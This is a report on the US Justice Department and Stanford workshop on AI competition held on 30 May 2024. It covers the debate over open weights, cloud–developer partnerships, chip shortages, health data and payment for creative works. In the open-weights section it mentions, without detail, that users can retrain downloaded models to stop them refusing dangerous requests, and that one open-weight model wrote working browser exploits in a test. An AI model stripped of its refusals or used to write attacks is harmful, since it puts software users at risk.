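# The US Justice Department and Stanford workshop on competition in AI, 30 May 2024

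## What the workshop was and who took part

On 30 May 2024 the Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department held a public one-day workshop at Stanford University on competition in artificial intelligence (AI). Stanford's Graduate School of Business and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) co-hosted it. Twenty-nine speakers from government, universities, technology companies, investment firms and the creative industries discussed whether a few large companies could come to control AI, and what the government should do about it. Officials who enforce competition law wanted to learn how the industry worked, and they made no rules and decided no cases at the workshop. The Division later published a summary of what they heard.

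The Division enforces federal competition law alongside the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a separate agency. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price fixing between rivals. Section 2 forbids a firm from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out competitors, though a monopoly won with a better product is lawful. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Most of this work has little to do with AI. For example, *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that four people and a company pleaded guilty in March 2025 to rigging bids for sports equipment sold to public schools in Mississippi and Louisiana. The Division can also file a statement of interest, which gives the US government's view, in lawsuits between other parties.

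Jonathan Kanter headed the Division as assistant attorney general at the time of the workshop. The Senate confirmed Gail Slater to the post in March 2025. In June 2026 Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct oversight of the Division, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*.

### The AI stack

Speakers repeatedly referred to the "AI stack", the layers of the industry from chips up to finished products. According to the Justice Department's summary report, *Promoting Competition in AI*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, described four layers. Semiconductors are at the bottom. Above them are cloud computing services, which rent out computers by the hour, then foundation models, and at the top the applications that people and businesses use. The applications earn the revenue that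 pays for the layers beneath them.

Competition law is concerned with how power in one layer affects the others. A firm that dominates cloud computing can decide which model developers get access to computers, and on what terms. Very large cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are called hyperscalers. Economists use the term vertical integration when one firm controls several layers, through ownership or close contracts. Vertical integration can make a system cheaper and smoother to run, but it can also leave a company that works in a single layer unable to connect to the others.

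A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, trained on a very large amount of data, that others can adapt to many uses. Large language models (LLMs), which produce text, are the best-known kind. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. Most of the speakers said "open source" when they meant open weights. The terms are not equivalent, since the open models that Stanford's Percy Liang remembered from the 2010s also came with their data and code. Speakers also contrasted Big Tech with "Little Tech", meaning startups and small technology firms.

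### The day at Stanford

The workshop took place in the Gunn Building, SIEPR's home on the Stanford campus, from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., with a free livestream. Susan Athey oversaw the program and questioned the first two guests. She was both the Division's chief economist and a Stanford professor and SIEPR senior fellow, according to SIEPR's *All eyes on AI* (2024). The sessions below follow the agenda in the Department of Justice's *Workshop on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), leaving out moderators and breaks.

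| Start | Session | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Opening remarks | Jonathan Kanter, Antitrust Division |
| 9:15 | The EU's AI Act | Věra Jourová, European Commission |
| 9:25 | AI infrastructure and foundation models | Percy Liang, Stanford |
| 9:55 | AI applications | Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI |
| 10:40 | Health care | Ben Handel and Ziad Obermeyer, University of California, Berkeley; Elena Viboch, General Catalyst; Allison Oelschlaeger, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services; David Kizner, Viz.ai |
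| 11:30 | Chips: conversation | Victor Peng, AMD |
| 11:45 | Chips: panel | Victor Peng; Chris Wolf, VMware by Broadcom; Mazhar Memon, OSCI Labs; Alex Gaynor, FTC; Blanche Savary de Beauregard, Mistral AI |
| 1:15 | Recorded remarks | Senator Amy Klobuchar |
| 1:30 | Foundation models | Karen Croxson, UK Competition and Markets Authority; Jayesh Govindarajan, Salesforce; Venky Ganesan, Menlo Ventures; David George, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) |
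| 2:30 | Keynote | Condoleezza Rice, Hoover Institution |
| 3:15 | Creators' rights: conversation | Kathi Vidal, US Patent and Trademark Office |
| 3:35 | Creators' rights: panel | Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA; David Lowery, University of Georgia; Michael Fricklas, Advance Publications; Jonathan Taplin, University of Southern California |
| 4:45 | Regulation | Elham Tabassi, National Institute of Standards and Technology; Atur Desai, Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; Shankar Ponnekanti, TrustLab; Ellen Goodman, Rutgers University |

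No session on this list was devoted to the cloud, although the Department of Justice's announcement, *Justice Department and Stanford University to Cohost Workshop*, listed "AI models, semiconductors, the cloud and AI applications" as topics for discussion. Models, chips and applications each had at least one session. There was also no session on the partnerships in which cloud companies invest in model developers and supply them with computing power, which were among the most debated competition issues of the time.

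Both subjects came up in other sessions. The organisers listed partnerships as a topic for the foundation models panel, where Croxson raised them. Klobuchar spoke in her recorded remarks about cloud providers favouring their own AI models, according to *Highlights from the DOJ's recent competition & AI workshop*, an account by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Division may have given partnerships no panel of their own partly because the FTC was already studying them, using its power to demand documents. Nobody who worked for a hyperscaler was on stage to explain or defend the partnerships.

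### Kanter's opening speech

Kanter, the Division's head, presented most of its position that day. In the prepared text of his speech, *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*, he used three historical examples to argue that antitrust enforcement at times of industrial change opens the way to innovation. The Standard Oil case split the oil trust into 34 companies, whose descendants include ExxonMobil and Chevron. The breakup of AT&T's telephone monopoly let competition grow among the new firms and, he argued, made room for the American internet industry. The Division's 2001 victory over Microsoft, he said, "opened up the modern digital economy".

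Three cases chosen because they ended well can illustrate this claim but not test it. A test would also need cases the government lost or dropped, technologies that flourished without a lawsuit, and some estimate of what would have happened to telephones or software had the government not intervened. The three cases also differ more than the speech suggests. Standard Oil and AT&T were broken up, while Microsoft stayed whole and accepted limits on its conduct. Some of the pieces later merged, as Exxon and Mobil did, so the survival of these companies is weak evidence of lasting rivalry between them. These objections don't show that Kanter is wrong. His successor, Gail Slater, repeated the argument in September 2025, crediting antitrust enforcement with breakthroughs from semiconductors to smartphones, according to Mintz's *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater’s Keynote Address* (2025).

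Kanter then described his concerns about AI. Models need enormous amounts of data and computing power, and companies that are already dominant have both. Network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, could then let those companies control the new markets. They also have a motive to do so, since a new technology might otherwise displace their existing business. He also warned that AI companies could use monopsony power, the power of a dominant buyer to push down what sellers are paid, against writers and artists.

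Estimates of training costs support the point about computing power. The Congressional Research Service's *Competition and Antitrust Concerns Related to Generative AI*, a briefing for Congress updated in November 2026, includes an estimate that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost around $390 million. But the briefing also notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training one of its models in about 57 days on 2,048 chips, a far smaller undertaking, though some analysts doubt that its cost estimates are complete. The briefing adds that several companies are spending heavily on foundation models, which may mean that the market is competitive for now, if small.

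Critics disputed Kanter's prescription more than his account of the history. The International Center for Law & Economics warned in published comments that too much enforcement could cause the harms it was meant to prevent, because officials who threaten to intervene whenever a large technology firm teams up with a startup or launches its own AI service may drive away an important competitor. *Antitrust and AI* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, interprets technological change differently. It describes AI as the next "gale of creative destruction" and argues that heavy-handed enforcement is premature because newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already lead in foundation models. Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, so how far this argument answers Kanter depends on whether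 one counts the two companies as independent newcomers.

There was less disagreement about the law itself. Kanter said that the Sherman and Clayton Acts already apply to AI. Rivals who combine to set prices are acting together, whether or not an algorithm helps them. The Justice Department and the FTC had addressed this issue in March 2024, in a statement of interest in a lawsuit over algorithmic pricing of hotel rooms. Kanter said that if AI firms broke the antitrust laws, the Division "will have something to say about it". ITIF also considers the existing legal framework adaptable enough for AI, but the two sides disagree about when to use it.

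### Who was on stage, and who was not

No speaker came from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic. These companies include the leading maker of AI chips, the three largest cloud companies and the developers of the best-known closed models. The closest to an exception was Ng, who appeared as the founder of DeepLearning.AI but had once led Google Brain and had joined Amazon's board of directors the month before.

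The agenda doesn't show whether the hosts invited these companies. Both sides had reasons to stay apart. The Division was suing Google in two monopolization cases at the time, and a company that expects an investigation has little to gain from answering questions in front of the investigators.

Those who did come had interests of their own:

- **AMD** competes with Nvidia in AI chips, so it gains when customers can mix parts from different suppliers.
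- **Mistral AI**, a French startup with 55 employees, released open-weight models and depended on larger companies for computing power and distribution. It had reason to want open models left alone, and partnerships too.
- **Salesforce** sells business software built on other companies' models, and does better if every model is available on every cloud.
- **VMware by Broadcom** sells software that lets businesses run AI on their own machines, an alternative to renting everything from a hyperscaler.
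- **SAG-AFTRA**, the performers' union, and **Advance Publications**, the owner of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, speak for people and firms whose work AI developers use for training, and want payment for it.

The investors had money in the companies under discussion. Andreessen Horowitz had led Mistral's funding round of December 2023, and it took part in the $6 billion round that xAI announced four days before the workshop. Salesforce and General Catalyst had joined the same Mistral round, so three of the organisations on the agenda held stakes in a fourth. Menlo Ventures had invested in Anthropic, whose models are closed and whose backers included Amazon and Google, but Menlo partner Ganesan praised openness on stage.

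SIEPR reports that participants held a range of views but agreed that open source is critical to innovation and fair competition. Several feared that providers of closed models would lobby to block open ones. George called this regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. He may have been right, but the companies he had in mind did not attend, so the participants' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if it had held up against those companies' objections.

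### The record

The hosts filmed the workshop and invited speakers to give short interviews. The summary report links to twelve of them. Kanter's speech is available as a prepared text, which differs slightly from what he said. SIEPR quotes him on the day's "degree of seriousness and urgency", a phrase that does not appear in the text.

The Division also took written comments from the public until 15 July 2024, and some of the missing companies were represented in these. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon and Google, submitted a comment with a study it had commissioned from the consultancy Copenhagen Economics. Chamber of Progress (2024), another technology industry group, warned against overly strict regulation. ITIF, a think tank, submitted *Comments to the US Department of Justice Antitrust Division* (2024), and the News/Media Alliance,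 which represents publishers, argued for strong enforcement.

The summary report is the fullest account of the sessions, but it omits Kanter's speech and only links to the public comments, so the trade associations' arguments don't appear in it. The Department of Justice states on the first page that the views of guests and panelists "do not necessarily represent the views of the Antitrust Division". The report is therefore evidence of what people argued at Stanford, but not that the Division agreed with them.

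It carries no date either. It mentions comments submitted after the workshop and calls Athey the "then-Chief Economist", so the Division finished it after she had left that post. The event page that links to it was last updated on 24 April 2025, so it was published between the summer of 2024 and that date. The Trump administration replaced the Biden administration during that period, and it is unclear from the available evidence which of the two released it.

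The Division's own perspective is clearest in the 14 questions for further study that close most of the chapters. Five concern chips, four foundation models, two health care, two regulation and one creators' rights. The first is what more there is to learn about the risks of "exclusive vertical stacks between hyperscalers and LLM providers", which covers the partnerships that had no panel. Another is how small AI companies can be sure of getting the chips and computing power they need to compete. The single question on creators is whether collective licensing, in which one organisation licenses many owners' works on common terms, could protect them, and what antitrust safeguards it would need. None of the 14 is about the effects of open weights, the subject on which the speakers had agreed most.

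## Foundation models: open weights, cloud partnerships and regulation

### Open weights

Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, began the workshop's case for open weights by arguing that science had benefited from openness. He said that in the 2010s it had let researchers build quickly on one another's work and agree on common tests such as ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images. By 2024 the leading developers worked largely out of public view. According to the Department of Justice's account, Liang said the result was a "hugely important technology which we don't understand". He asked developers to give academics access to training data and to enough computing power to study how large models behave.

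Open weights meet only part of that request. A researcher who downloads a model can run, examine and retrain it, but can't see its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

Andrew Ng feared that the economy could come to depend on a very small number of model providers, and he called open source "one of our best tools" for preventing a new choke point. If businesses can download a model that is good enough, they can switch to it when a closed provider raises its prices or cuts them off. Susan Athey made the same point in an interview quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), saying that just two or three open models could constrain the closed ones if their quality was high enough. Ng wanted the government to help by buying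 open models itself.

Jayesh Govindarajan of Salesforce said that open weights let companies with few resources build on models that took many resources to develop. David George of Andreessen Horowitz thought open weights would be a "major swing factor" in how many model developers end up mattering. But he also complained that cloud companies were trying to commoditise models, keeping model developers' profits low. Free weights have the same effect, since nobody can charge much for a model when a similar one is free to download. This helps startups that build applications but may hurt those that sell models.

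ITIF argued in its comment that regulators should consider what a model's licence permits as well as what people can download. It cited a ranking by Thibault Schrepel and Jason Potts that rated Cohere's Aya model as more open than BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research community. Both were fully accessible, but BLOOM's licence restricted how people could use it. ITIF also defended closed models, arguing that they limit free riding and so preserve the incentive to invent.

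Ng's hope depended on open models staying close to the best closed ones, and by late 2026 they had. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap at launch has shown no steady trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be wider.

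A lag of three or four months is short enough to give most business customers an alternative, though not those who need the very best model. But the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind and came from Amazon. A company that wants an American model without depending on a hyperscaler therefore still needs a hyperscaler to keep releasing open-weight models, although any copy it has already downloaded will keep working whatever Amazon does.

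That permanence is also the main objection to open weights. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts and fix its safeguards. Once the weights are public, the company loses this control over other people's copies, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Neither the summary report nor SIEPR's account of the day includes a speaker who argued that some models might be too dangerous to release. The summary report lists "risks of open-source models" as a topic of Liang's talk but describes none. SIEPR quotes him as saying, "Right now, I don't see substantial evidence that the marginal risk is high", meaning the danger an open model adds to what people could already do without it. Ng joked that someone could use AI to create bioweapons, but could use an Excel spreadsheet too. Athey did name safety as something to weigh against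 the benefits of openness, but in an interview on the sidelines.

Liang said "right now" in May 2024, and the evidence has changed since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the same model about half a year behind the best closed ones. That lag gives defenders time to prepare with stronger tools. But nobody is watching for attackers on a private copy of GLM-5.3, as the owners of closed models can on theirs. The benefits of open weights may still outweigh the risk, but Liang's reason for setting the risk aside no longer holds, at least for cyberattacks.

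### Partnerships between cloud companies and model developers

Karen Croxson of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened the foundation models panel by describing three risks that the CMA had set out the month before. Firms that control inputs such as computing power could restrict access to shield themselves from competition. Firms strong in the markets where people use AI could distort customers' choice of model. Partnerships between the main players could strengthen firms that already hold power over both the inputs and the markets where people use AI.

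Her team had counted more than 90 linked investments and partnerships. Computer Weekly's *CMA set to tackle interconnected web of strategic AI partnerships* names Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as the companies at their centre. The count measures how connected the industry is, but it is weak evidence of harm. The investments differ greatly in size. Microsoft's stake in Mistral was reportedly $16 million, less than 1% of the company according to ICLE, while its investment in OpenAI was $13.75 billion.

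Govindarajan described how a single deal could do damage. Foundation models, he said, are "low level building blocks that entire stacks are going to get built on". He gave only the outline. Filled in, the process would go like this:

1. A hyperscaler invests in a model developer and supplies its computing power. In return, the developer offers its model on that cloud alone.
2. Businesses that want the model have to rent that cloud. They move their data there and write their software around the model.
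3. Leaving becomes expensive, because a business would have to move its data, rewrite its software and find another model.
4. Rival clouds lose customers because they can't offer the model. Rival developers find that many potential customers have already committed to someone else's.
5. A newcomer that only makes models, or only runs a cloud, struggles to enter the market. It needs a whole stack, which very few companies can afford.

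The process stalls at the second step if customers can easily replace the model. For many customers, an open-weight model that is three months behind and runs on any cloud is a good enough replacement, so the dispute over open weights matters to this dispute too.

George's complaint about commoditised models implies a different strategy, in which a cloud company offers many models because it wants them to be cheap and interchangeable. Amazon's Bedrock service fits this account. According to ITIF, it offers models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral and Stability AI. Microsoft's position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider fits Govindarajan's account, in which a cloud company keeps the best model to itself to lock customers in.

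Blanche Savary de Beauregard, Mistral's general counsel, had defended partnerships that morning on the chips panel. She said that a "pure player" like Mistral, with no ties to the established technology companies, needs such partnerships. She worried about the inquiries into these deals by the FTC and European authorities, because some interventions could reduce competition. If regulators scare hyperscalers away from investing, she argued, independent developers will run short of computing power, while the hyperscalers can still build their own models.

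This is a good argument against banning partnerships but a much weaker defence of exclusive ones, since a startup that needs a cloud provider doesn't need a contract that bars it from using others. The terms of the deals therefore matter more than their existence, and in May 2024 outsiders knew few of those terms.

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion by the agency's count. The cloud providers received significant equity and a share of revenue. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's own cloud, which the FTC's staff called "circular spending". Anthropic, for example, reportedly agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. One cloud provider noted internally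 that it was taking little risk, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner failed.

Several of the terms resemble the start of Govindarajan's process. More than one partnership restricted what the developer could do with other clouds. In at least one, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers. Switching clouds was also slow. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to move.

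The staff also found that the partnerships gave all three hyperscalers, which develop AI models themselves, confidential information about companies they might compete with. The workshop summary does not mention this problem. One hyperscaler saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

Other findings support Savary de Beauregard. The developers got engineering help, access to business customers and discounts on computing, some much larger than those cloud companies advertise. The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and said measuring the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies in the market.

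Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, thought even the staff's list of possible effects went too far. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Holyoak, supported publication but called that part speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Their objection doesn't undermine the findings on contract terms. The FTC has good evidence of what the companies agreed and of the cost of switching, but that evidence doesn't establish that rivals lost customers or that newcomers stayed out.

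### How prone AI markets are to concentration

These worries assume that the companies with the most data and computing power will come to dominate AI, a view Jonathan Kanter had set out in his opening speech. ICLE and ITIF disputed it. ICLE's best evidence was that OpenAI produced the first hugely successful chatbot, ChatGPT, even though Google and Meta had far more data and years of experience in AI research. In April 2023 ChatGPT reportedly had 206.7 million unique visitors, against 19.5 million for Google's Bard. ICLE's explanation was that, beyond a certain amount, more data adds little, and better training methods or more carefully chosen data help more. ITIF added that developers can use public, licensed or synthetic data, and can rent computing power even from a rival, as Anthropic did from Google.

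This argument is persuasive about data but less so about computing power. OpenAI overtook Google with the help of a supercomputer that Microsoft had built exclusively for OpenAI. ITIF cites Anthropic as a startup that freely rented computing power from a rival, Google, but Google had also invested in Anthropic, and the FTC investigated their partnership.

Both think tanks argued that partnerships add competition by giving startups the means to challenge the leaders. ICLE stressed that the partnerships involved minority stakes without control, and that there were no reports of exclusivity in the deals it examined, which were Amazon's with Anthropic and Microsoft's with Mistral and Inflection. ITIF also used Amazon and Anthropic as its example, noting that Google sold Anthropic's models through its cloud too. The argument is harder to make for Microsoft and OpenAI, whose exclusive arrangement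 had been public since 2019.

Later events support the think tanks' view of competition between models. OpenAI's early lead did not last, and by December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the index that Raschka used. But Anthropic relied on funding from Amazon and Google. Such partnerships can increase competition between models while leaving the same few companies in control of the cloud, and Croxson was concerned about competition in both markets.

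### Regulating models or their uses

Ng compared a foundation model to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a dialysis machine but also guide a bomb. He argued that society regulates those uses rather than the motor itself. George agreed that for now policymakers should "regulate how people use those models" and let the technology develop.

The comparison works well when a business stands between the model and the person it might harm. Victor Peng of AMD pointed out that a mistake in a medical application matters far more than a poor film recommendation. A regulator can set strict rules for hospitals without applying them to film services or to the developer of the model that both use.

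But Ng's comparison of models to motors also assumes that the danger arises only when someone builds the model into a product, and that regulators can reach that person. A bomb-maker who uses a motor still has to know how to make a bomb, whereas a capable model can supply some of the knowledge and do some of the work. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, the model wrote the attacks itself. An attacker who did the same at home would be breaking the law, but officials would have no product to inspect beforehand. Ng's premise isn't quite right about motors either, since the US government sets efficiency standards for many of them.

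Separately, George warned about regulatory capture, as did Venky Ganesan of Menlo Ventures, who predicted that regulators would be "inundated with lobbyists from big tech". George was especially suspicious of Big Tech's talk about safety, which he called "safety-ism". He also argued that new agencies and paperwork favour large companies, because startups can't afford the staff to comply.

The point about motives is fairly weak, because a self-interested company can propose a good rule, and investors in startups have their own reasons to oppose one. The point about costs is stronger, though lighter duties for small companies would partly address it. Even Ganesan, a critic of regulation, suggested that developers should document their safety procedures, as a "good way of building early warning signals". That rule would apply to the people who make models, so he went beyond regulating how models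 are used.

Condoleezza Rice warned that anyone who writes rules in advance for something that changes this quickly is "almost always going to make mistakes", and that overregulation of the kind she saw in Europe could stop the United States from outpacing China. She wanted the people who build the technology to take part in the discussion. As secretary of state she had been reluctant to send busy experts to rule-making conferences, but she had since learned how influential those meetings could be. Her advice conflicts with George's wish to keep Big Tech from setting the rules, since many of the people who build the technology work for those companies.

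Senator Amy Klobuchar and Věra Jourová of the European Commission argued for regulation. Klobuchar wanted "guardrails in place", written by people who love competition but watch for monopolies. Jourová argued that good rules attract investment because laws that protect people, or that open markets "sealed by those who have become too big to compete against", create trust and legal certainty. She cited the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as a success, while ICLE lists it among measures that may weaken competition in AI. Jourová and Rice made opposite predictions about investment, and the summary of their remarks contains no figures that would help decide between them.

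The EU's AI Act regulates both AI models and their uses. It places duties on companies that use AI for sensitive purposes and on developers of general-purpose models, but exempts many open models from some of the developers' duties.

On the regulation panel, Atur Desai of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that there is "no AI or complex technology exception" to federal consumer finance law, so lenders have to obey it whatever software they use. Ellen Goodman of Rutgers University replied, in effect, that no such law covers many of the harms from AI, and that the First Amendment's protection of speech rules out some such laws. She also warned that the threat of liability under unclear rules could deter small businesses.

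Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wanted clearer rules, because standards often call for systems to be "secure or non-discriminatory" without explaining what that means. She proposed agreed definitions, test methods and ways to check that a product conforms. Shankar Ponnekanti of TrustLab thought more detailed benchmarks would help competition, because a company that can compare models closely can switch between them instead of depending on one.

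The panel also considered licensing. Goodman doubted it could work yet, because attempts at standards had not produced good measures of a model's risk or capability, or a good way to set a threshold. She added that licensing is "a gatekeeping mechanism" and so raises competition concerns. The lack of good measures makes those concerns worse, because an official who can't measure how dangerous a model is will be tempted to judge the applicant's size, money and paperwork instead, and established companies have the most of all three.

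## Chips, patient records and creative works: access to what AI needs

Karen Croxson had warned that firms that control an important input could restrict access to it. Other sessions dealt with access to chips, patient records and creative works. Two companies can't use the same chip at once, so in a shortage some go without. Copying a patient record costs almost nothing, so access depends on what its holder and privacy laws allow. AI developers already had many of the creative works, and the argument was about whether they should pay for them.

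### Chips

Victor Peng, AMD's president, explained why AI runs on chips originally used for video games. A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in a laptop, is a "jack of all trades" that works through tasks one after another. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many calculations at once. Drawing a picture requires this because the chip has to work out the colour of millions of dots. Generative AI requires it too. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs, along with the networking and software that make them work as one machine. Peng described the data centres that house them as "multiple Ikea-sized buildings large".

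Nvidia, later a subject of Division inquiries, leads the market for these chips and also makes CUDA, the software many developers use to program them. Peng argued that a fully closed system "from the chip all the way up" could slow innovation at every level. If a company's chips work only with its own networking equipment and software, its customers can't use a rival's better network switch, and they have to replace everything else to use a better chip. When parts from different companies work together, a company can compete by making just one of them well.

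Peng said AMD makes much of its software open source partly for this reason. He still wanted the government to "wait and see", and to step in only if the playing field became less level. But by then, customers may have written years of code for one company's chips.

According to the Department of Justice, the panel heard that powerful training chips were rare and that companies able to assemble them into an efficient system were "even more rare". Blanche Savary de Beauregard of the startup Mistral, who had defended partnerships with cloud companies, called this a "massive bottleneck". The shortage also affected Mistral's customers, because those who wanted to run its models on their own machines had to queue for chips. This weakened one of the main attractions of open weights and left customers more dependent on the cloud.

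It also made raising money harder. A startup needs money to buy computing power, but without computing power it struggles to persuade investors that it is a "realistic actor for the future". Mazhar Memon of OSCI Labs described a similar loop among the leaders, in which the company with the best model, hardware or data can build its next model faster than anyone else. A startup can escape the loop, as Mistral did by completing two funding rounds and releasing several models in about a year, but Mistral had help from the large technology companies.

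Chris Wolf of VMware by Broadcom gave the counterexample of one of his company's production applications, which answered a large volume of queries with only four GPUs by using software that shares the chips efficiently. Broadcom also used several models and had switched between them as the technology improved. But Wolf was talking about using a model, while Savary de Beauregard was talking mainly about training one. Even DeepSeek's unusually economical training run took about 500 times as many chips as Wolf's application. His example suggests that small companies can build applications despite a shortage of chips, but not that they can compete with the makers of the models.

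Peng told the panel that a competing chip was "coming to your rescue". More chips would ease one of the two shortages, but customers would still need a company that could assemble them. Technology trade groups disagreed about how serious the problem was. CCIA wrote that hardware limits were not creating significant barriers for newcomers, partly because smaller models need fewer resources, but Chamber of Progress called access to computing "the biggest bottleneck in the AI supply chain".

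Chamber of Progress wanted Congress to speed up permits for subsidised chip factories and permanently fund computing power for researchers. Other speakers had also worried about academics' access to computing power. Venky Ganesan asked whether academics could do unbiased research when GPUs were so expensive, and Condoleezza Rice said that no combination of universities could build large language models on a commercial scale. The chips panel also favoured public investment in AI, but according to the summary, nobody on it proposed requiring chip makers or cloud companies to supply startups on particular terms.

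### Patient records

Hospitals, insurers and government health programmes hold most of the records that developers of medical AI want. Ziad Obermeyer, a professor at Berkeley, argued that restrictions on this data stop companies from competing on the quality of their algorithms. Suppose two companies sell software for spotting strokes on brain scans, and each tested its product on scans from its own partner hospitals. One reports 95% accuracy and the other 90%. A buyer can't tell which is better, because the second company's patients may have been harder to diagnose. The company with better access to hospitals may then win the sale even if its product is worse.

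Developers also had to pass background checks and sign data-use agreements before they could see records. Obermeyer proposed making data more accessible so that companies could test on the same records. ImageNet served this purpose for image recognition. Providing a shared test is easier than providing training data, because the test would need far fewer records and a trusted organisation could run the companies' software on its own computers without releasing any of them.

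David Kizner of Viz.ai, which makes software that detects urgent medical conditions, said access alone wouldn't be enough for training. Somebody first has to annotate the records, for example by marking where on a scan the problem is, which is slow and expensive. Kizner also complained that the Food and Drug Administration did not allow algorithms to improve in real time. There is a competitive argument for allowing this, but continuous change would make Obermeyer's comparisons harder, since a test result might no longer describe the product a hospital was using.

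Ben Handel, an economist at Berkeley, worried about a company getting too much access to its rivals' data. In 2022 UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest commercial health insurer in the United States, bought Change Healthcare for about $13 billion. Change ran the country's largest claims clearinghouse, a service that sends doctors' and hospitals' payment requests to insurers. Handel said the purchase let UnitedHealth "assess and learn about the strategies of their rivals".

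The Division had sued to block the purchase and lost. Handel was one of the government's expert witnesses, which the workshop summary does not mention. Judge Carl Nichols described the government's case in *United States of America v. UnitedHealth Group Incorporated* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2022). The government argued that UnitedHealth would gain rights to use rival insurers' claims data and would have a reason to pass what it learned to its own insurance business. It also argued that rivals would develop fewer new ideas because they would expect UnitedHealth to copy them, leaving customers with less competition.

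Nichols assumed that UnitedHealth would gain some useful data, since it would inherit Change's rights to use about a quarter of all commercial claims data for other purposes. But he found the rest of the argument speculative. UnitedHealth's services arm, Optum, earned about $63 billion a year from outside customers, who might leave if it misused their data. The company had banned sharing such data since 2007, and the court saw no evidence of violations. No rival insurer testified that it would innovate less. Handel had not reviewed the claims data that Optum already received from rivals, so he couldn't say how much the purchase would add.

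The judge required UnitedHealth to sell Change's claims-editing software, as it had already offered to do, and UnitedHealth's purchase of Change closed on 3 October 2022, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Suit Seeking Injunction Against United/Change Merger Found to be Without Merit* (2022), an account by Change's lawyers. Handel was therefore repeating at Stanford an argument that a judge had found unproven. But the judge was predicting what UnitedHealth would do with the data, so the ruling doesn't establish what it did afterwards.

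The case also complicates Obermeyer's remedy. Processed insurance claims can reveal the discounts an insurer has negotiated and how it decides what to pay. Opening them to everyone would expose every insurer's strategy to its competitors. Brain scans reveal much less about a hospital's business, so they are better suited to sharing. Handel left open whether claims data should stay with the companies that hold it, pass to firms that don't use it themselves, or be regulated.

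Allison Oelschlaeger of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the largest public health insurance programmes, said organisations keep data to themselves because it is valuable and because they have to protect patients' privacy. Removing names and other identifying details helps protect privacy, but a panelist warned that it can also make the data less useful, according to Hogan Lovells. CMS already released some data for research, and it had worked to let patients share their own records with "whoever they want", including AI developers.

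Elena Viboch of the investment firm General Catalyst wanted regulators to go further. She proposed requiring large healthcare companies to give innovative newcomers access to the records they hold, and letting patients who changed provider take their algorithms as well as their data. Making data portable respects patients' wishes, but a startup would have to recruit patients one at a time, while a large insurer already has millions of records. Making algorithms portable would be harder still, because a hospital would have to run software that another hospital had chosen, and someone would have to pay the developer. The Division's question for further study mentioned only the data.

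### Payment for creative works

Kanter had based his warning about monopsony power on generative AI's dependence on writing, art and other human creations. If one developer dominates, creators can't seek a better offer from a competitor. He thought AI companies could exploit this power "on levels we have never seen before". With less to gain, fewer people would write, compose or report, and he feared that the damage that market power on the internet had done to journalism would spread to other creative work.

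For example, suppose the owner of a newspaper archive would accept $1 million for the right to train on it, and each AI developer values this right at $5 million. If there is only one developer, it can get the right for little more than $1 million, because the owner's only alternative is to get nothing. If two developers bid for an exclusive licence, they will outbid each other until the price is close to $5 million. If the law lets developers use the archive for free, the owner gets nothing, however many developers there are.

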